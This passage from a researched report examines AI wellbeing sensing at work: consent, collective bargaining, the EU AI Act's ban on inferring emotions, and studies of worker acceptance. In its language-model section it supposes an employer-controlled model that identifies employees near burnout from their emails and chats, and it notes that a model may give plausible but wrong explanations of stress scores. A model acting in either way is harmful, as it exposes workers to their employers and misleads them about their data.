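Those who favour better design and individual choice can point out that workers want different things. A ban would take the app away from the woman who wanted help bringing up her long hours, as well as from the people who feared it. Sensing can also protect health directly. In *Digital Surveillance*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), ten of 11 stakeholders said such tools can warn workers about health and safety problems, such as when an assembly worker's heart rate is too high. Kawakami and colleagues recommend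 letting workers decide whether, when and with whom to share their data, and letting them withdraw consent. If employers kept to those terms, many of the harms participants described would be less likely.

The employer also controls whether it keeps to any limits on sensing. A worker who suspects a breach has to complain to the organisation that committed it, usually without being able to see the system. Collective bargaining deals with this better, because a union can demand information and object without exposing a worker whose reason is medical. Data & Society's *Challenging Worker Datafication* (2023) describes bargaining over data, privacy laws and workers' own data collection as responses to different parts of the problem. Kawakami and colleagues suggest unions as a way to challenge misuse, so support for better design can go together with support for collective power.

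There is little evidence yet that representation makes monitoring less stressful. In *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*, Siegel, König and Jörg surveyed blue-collar workers at 29 organisations in Germany. Employers there must involve works councils, which represent employees inside a company, when they introduce monitoring systems, and the councils can block some changes. More monitoring was associated with more stress, and the researchers found no evidence that an influential works council, or a supervisor who consulted staff, weakened this link. This is evidence against the hope that consultation makes people comfortable with monitoring, but it is weaker evidence against works councils themselves, because a council may help most by keeping a system out, which would prevent the stress altogether.

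Legal limits would also protect people who have no union. According to the California Labor Lab's *The Impacts of Electronic Monitoring on Worker Mental Health*, a majority of US workers in a national survey supported legislation to regulate electronic monitoring. But a law needs enforcement, and the former union organiser in the consent study said the US labour board was slow and its penalties were too small to worry a company.

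The EU went further on 2 February 2025, when Article 5 of its AI Act began to ban AI that infers emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, so software that judges mood only from the wording of emails falls outside it. Under the same guidelines, employers cannot use the exception to justify general stress monitoring or burnout detection. The Act does not count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions, so the ban does not rule out a system that warns tired drivers. The ban also does not cover predictions of job performance as such. Annex III classes AI for monitoring and evaluating workers as high-risk, and Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using it, but not to obtain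 their consent. The duties for these high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027.

Some people would prefer employers not to use wellbeing sensing at all. One participant in the consent study said, "even if I consent, I reject the premise of this system", and suggested that the employer give each worker $500 to spend on health technology or a gym, without asking what they bought. This would give workers many of the private benefits of sensing without giving the employer any data. It would not help the worker who wanted her manager to see her hours, but she could show him the data from her own device. A governor in the storyboard study objected more fundamentally, calling such apps "palliative care" for problems that the organisation should fix. If people are exhausted because there are too few of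 them, an employer can usually find this out by asking, provided they feel safe enough to answer.

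## What makes workers adopt or refuse wellbeing AI

In the 28 interviews, workers raised many objections to passive sensing enabled AI (PSAI), but it is hard to tell from an interview which part of a system someone objects to. A worker who dislikes a camera that reports her stress to her manager may object to the camera, the stress score or her manager seeing it. Das Swain and De Choudhury, with Lan Gao, Abhirup Mondal and Gregory Abowd, tried to separate these objections in a survey, *Sensible and Sensitive AI for Worker Wellbeing*, which won a Best Paper award at CHI 2024. In Khoury College's *Northeastern at ACM CHI 2024*, Das Swain traces the survey to the interviewees' worry that PSAI might become "surveillance tools rather than personal aids".

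### Which features workers preferred

The researchers asked 101 information workers to weigh the benefits and harms of hypothetical PSAI tools. The tools differed in four ways, which Millar (2024), in *Khoury researchers showcase record 28 works at CHI 2024*, sets out along with the workers' responses:

| What differed | More acceptable | Less acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool senses | Use of time, physical activity | Cameras |
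| Whether it senses life outside work | Language tracking limited to work | Language tracking beyond work |
| What the AI infers | Wellbeing | Performance |
| Who receives the results | Only the worker | Other people |

The second row applies only to tools that track people's language online. Outside work, such a tool might read messages to family and friends, whereas a weekend step count reveals much less.

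On average, participants were willing to adopt only 20% of the tools. This average doesn't show what share of workers would use PSAI, because every participant might have accepted one tool in five, or a fifth of them might have accepted every tool and the rest none. It also depends on the mix of tools, and would probably have been higher if fewer of them had used cameras. Millar reports the direction of each preference but not its size, so a designer cannot tell from this account whether removing the camera or keeping results from the manager would persuade more people to adopt a tool.

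The survey supports the interviewees' unease about webcams and their reluctance to have inferences about them shared. Respondents' preference for inferences about wellbeing over performance also fits the interviewees' concern about consequences for their jobs, because a performance score is easier to use in a pay review. The interviewees disagreed about the use of data from outside work, and the survey suggests that workers' acceptance depends partly on the kind of data.

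Interviewees wanted to negotiate an inference before anyone else saw it, but the study did not test this. The tools differed in who received the results, but not in whether workers could correct those results first, whose device the tool ran on, how accurate it was, or whether it left people free to keep unusual hours.

The workers preferred wellbeing insights, although the EU's AI Act is stricter about inferring emotions than about predicting performance. But they also disliked sharing the results, so their answers are little evidence that staff want employers to monitor their wellbeing.

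### What academics wanted to control

Interviews with another group of workers help explain some of these preferences. In *Measured Enough*, Abdalazim, Zanardi and colleagues (2026) asked 20 academic workers, from PhD students and engineers to professors, about a fictional app called Delphi. The app would record heart rate, movement, and phone and computer use, report on stress and concentration, and suggest when to take a break.

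Participants considered two stories about an app called Delphi. In one, a self-employed illustrator uses it for himself. In the other, a software company offers it free to any employee who asks. Only the employee sees the results, but employees can choose to let managers see anonymous reports that combine many people's data. They can also keep all their data on their own devices, but the app then does less.

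Participants mostly wanted the app to collect data only at work. One professor saw her working day as a public space and her nights as private, so she did not want the app to track her sleep. But she would readily give a smartphone information about herself and her performance in return for something useful. Several participants considered cameras and microphones especially sensitive. One called them "a deal breaker", while another would accept a microphone but not a camera.

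Workers also wanted to control when the app interrupted them. One participant said that if the app told her to take a break when she was ten minutes from finishing a task, she would refuse and take a longer break afterwards. Others liked reports and suggestions but did not want an app planning their day. The CHI 2024 survey did not vary how the app intervened, but people might turn off an annoying app even if they accept the data it collects.

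Some participants would share anonymous, combined reports with their organisation. Others feared that a manager would misread the data and make a bad decision, and some would rather show it to a specialist who could help. One preferred an outside company to run the system because the employer had a conflict of interest, but another worried that a company like Google or Facebook would use the data to sell advertising.

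Combining workers' data protects them less in a small team. If a manager of four sees high average stress and knows that three of them are fine, the manager can easily guess who is struggling.

These academics' answers are about as favourable as an employer could hope for. The illustrator ends up less overworked and does more sport, and the company's scheme is free and optional. Academics also often have more freedom over their schedules than other office workers. The interviews show which terms might make such an app acceptable, but none of the participants had to install it.

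### What happened when workers used a stress-support agent

Microsoft researchers had already tested a similar idea on real work computers. *Towards Successful Deployment of Wellbeing Sensing Technologies* (Suh, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) describes four studies of a program that detects high stress and suggests a short exercise. In the first, 16 people in focus groups discussed mock-ups. They liked the idea, and one imagined the program interrupting an argument by giving them an excuse to take a call. But some worried that a camera or microphone would record their children, or that someone would use the recordings against them in court. The fourth was the storyboard study by Kawakami and colleagues. People used the program only in the second and third studies.

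In the second study, 50 information workers ran the sensing software for four weeks and rated their stress. The software analysed webcam video, typing, mouse movements, application use, email and calendars. The resulting model detected high stress with an F1 score of up to 78%. Facial expressions were the most useful signal, but participants were least comfortable with the webcam. Removing the webcam would make the software more acceptable but probably less accurate.

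How comfortable participants were with sharing data depended on who would see it and why. Some would let a direct manager see data about their meetings, and some would let human resources see their stress levels "to promote wellbeing". Although the participants had used the sensors, their answers about what they would allow were still hypothetical.

The third study gave 86 workers a chatbot for four weeks. Half received automatic prompts when their estimated stress passed a threshold, and the other half scheduled exercises in their calendars. The exercises took under five minutes and drew on two established forms of talking therapy. The program updated its stress estimate every 30 seconds by averaging five components: emails received, the day's meetings, how far into the day it was, facial expressions and heart rate.

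Three of those components describe the working day rather than the person, so a calm worker could get a higher score because it was late afternoon and her calendar was full. Part of the score therefore measures neither reported stress nor bodily arousal, which adds another version of the "semantic gap" between the two.

Participants' stress fell by an average of 0.34 points on a five-point scale after an exercise and by 0.41 after an exercise called "Think through my stress". Both groups did the exercises, so the comparison does not show how much an ordinary five-minute break would have helped. The program also sent its prompts after stress had peaked, when it tends to fall by itself.

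Of the people who scheduled their own exercises, 77% wanted automatic prompts. Of the people who received automatic prompts, 70% thought they were a good reminder. But frequent prompts disrupted people's concentration, a problem that is easy to overlook before using the feature, and participants asked for more control over them.

The program also had to be tuned to each user. Suh and colleagues found that personalised stress models outperformed generic ones, and that tuning required early prompts. One focus group participant would give the program feedback but would stop using it if it had not learned after ten failures. The program is therefore least accurate when new users are deciding whether to keep it.

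Running the program on a work computer also caused problems. One participant did not know whether to rate work stress or personal stress. Another did not normally open the computer at weekends, so the program would miss whatever happened then. Suh and colleagues contrast this kind of sensing with employee assistance programmes, through which US employers offer staff counselling. Federal law protects the confidentiality of that counselling, which is occasional and separate from the job, and a sensor that is always on makes that separation much harder.

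Suh and colleagues group the problems they found into five "misalignments", over the boundary between work and private life, data ownership, values and incentives, the definition of wellbeing, and power. Incentives seem especially important for adoption. An employer that pays for the system may expect higher productivity, while workers may hesitate to use it because they think it will make them less productive. Many participants in the chatbot study said it was hard to fit self-care into the working day, and better stress detection would not give them more time for it.

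Four weeks of real use is stronger evidence than a survey about hypothetical tools, but it does not establish that workers would adopt the program. The participants had agreed to take part in research, and the results do not show how many would have kept using the program afterwards.

### Letting people configure what their data mean

Das Swain's later project, DYMOND, gave people some control over how a system interprets their data. C4TBH (2025) describes how 25 people with depression used a configurable passive sensing system for six weeks. Patients often abandon such systems because "seamless" monitoring feels impersonal, opaque and hard to trust. DYMOND was deliberately "seamful", meaning that it exposed the points at which a person might want to step in. The researchers found four of these (the examples are only illustrations):

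- **The context the model uses.** Someone might want it to know about a holiday or a new job.
- **How it interprets behaviour.** A day at home could be withdrawal for one person and rest for another.
- **What a prediction means.** "Low mood" in the app may not match what the person means by it.
- **What sensing cannot cover.** A phone can record that someone slept badly, but not that they are grieving.

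The academics wanted control over data collection, prompts and sharing. DYMOND adds control over the inference, which could prevent some of the mistakes that the 28 interviewees wanted time to correct. For example, the father who collects his children at three could tell the system about his evening work once instead of explaining it after every flag.

Participants also needed help interpreting their data with others, and adapting the system to each person was hard to scale. C4TBH gives no figures on whether the settings kept people using the system or improved their health, so DYMOND is better evidence of where people want control than of the effects of that control.

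Employees also may not use these settings as patients do. Patients have a reason to make the system accurate, because accurate results may help with their treatment, but an employee whose manager sees the results has a reason to make them flattering, perhaps by telling the system that a 60-hour week is normal. An employer who expected this might restrict the settings. The settings could also reveal private information. For example, a worker who asks the system to ignore every Thursday afternoon may reveal a regular medical appointment. DYMOND's findings are more likely to apply to a tool whose results and settings only the worker can see.

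### Language models as advisers and informants

A person could also correct a system by talking to it. In *Teacher, Trainer, Counsel, Spy*, Das Swain and Saha (2024) compare the abilities of large language models, AI systems that process and write text, with known problems of workplace wellbeing tools. They argue that these models could narrow or widen the gap between such tools and what workers need. The models can handle large volumes of data and converse in ordinary language, and both abilities could help a worker or expose her.

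Suppose Ana's app gives her a high stress score on Wednesday. A language model could explain the score by telling her that she slept five hours and had six meetings, and she could add that she was up with a sick child. The model could then help her write to her manager to ask for a later deadline without sharing any sensor data.

If Ana's employer controlled the model, a manager could ask it which of 40 employees seemed close to burning out, and it could answer from emails, calendars and chats that no manager would have time to read. Ana might also tell a friendly chatbot things that no wristband could detect, and her employer's system would then hold a written record of her comment about her child. Participants in Microsoft's study already wanted to keep their conversations with the chatbot private.

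Explanations can also mislead workers, because the language model may not have produced the score it is explaining. If the model does not have data on which signals raised Ana's score, it can only offer a plausible guess. A fluent but wrong explanation could persuade her to accept a mistake she would have questioned from the number alone.

Researchers have continued to develop supportive uses. *AI on My Shoulder* (2025), by Das Swain, Saha and colleagues, presents an "empathetic coworker" for front-office staff, based on a language model. *TrustmeWatcher* (2026) describes a workplace sensing app designed to explain its predictions and let people visibly pause its camera and eye tracker. It treats measured and self-reported productivity as separate perspectives because the two can differ. These designs address real complaints, but a pause button only helps workers who can use it without having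 to explain themselves to their manager.

Some evidence of the harmful uses comes from real workplaces. Two of the workers whom Sum and colleagues interviewed had worked under AI that judged their emotions. Each time it flagged them for breaking rigid rules about how to carry themselves, they got a strike, and three strikes meant dismissal. Two cases are too few to show how common this is, but they show that some employers have used such inferences to punish workers. *The slippery slope to function creep* warns that employers may also use AI introduced for health, safety and wellbeing to monitor performance. In May 2025, an inquiry by the parliament of Victoria, Australia, recommended new laws on workplace surveillance.

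*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which workers relied less on AI recommendations when an evaluator could see their reliance, even though relying less lowered their performance. They had some reason to worry, because workers who evaluated others penalised three additional uses of AI advice slightly more than one wrong answer. The experiment did not involve sensing or stress, but asking for help with stress may be at least as embarrassing as asking for help with a task. Workers may therefore avoid even a tool they find useful if their manager can see them using it, which is a practical reason to adopt the proposal in the consent study by Chowdhary and colleagues that managers should not know who has joined.
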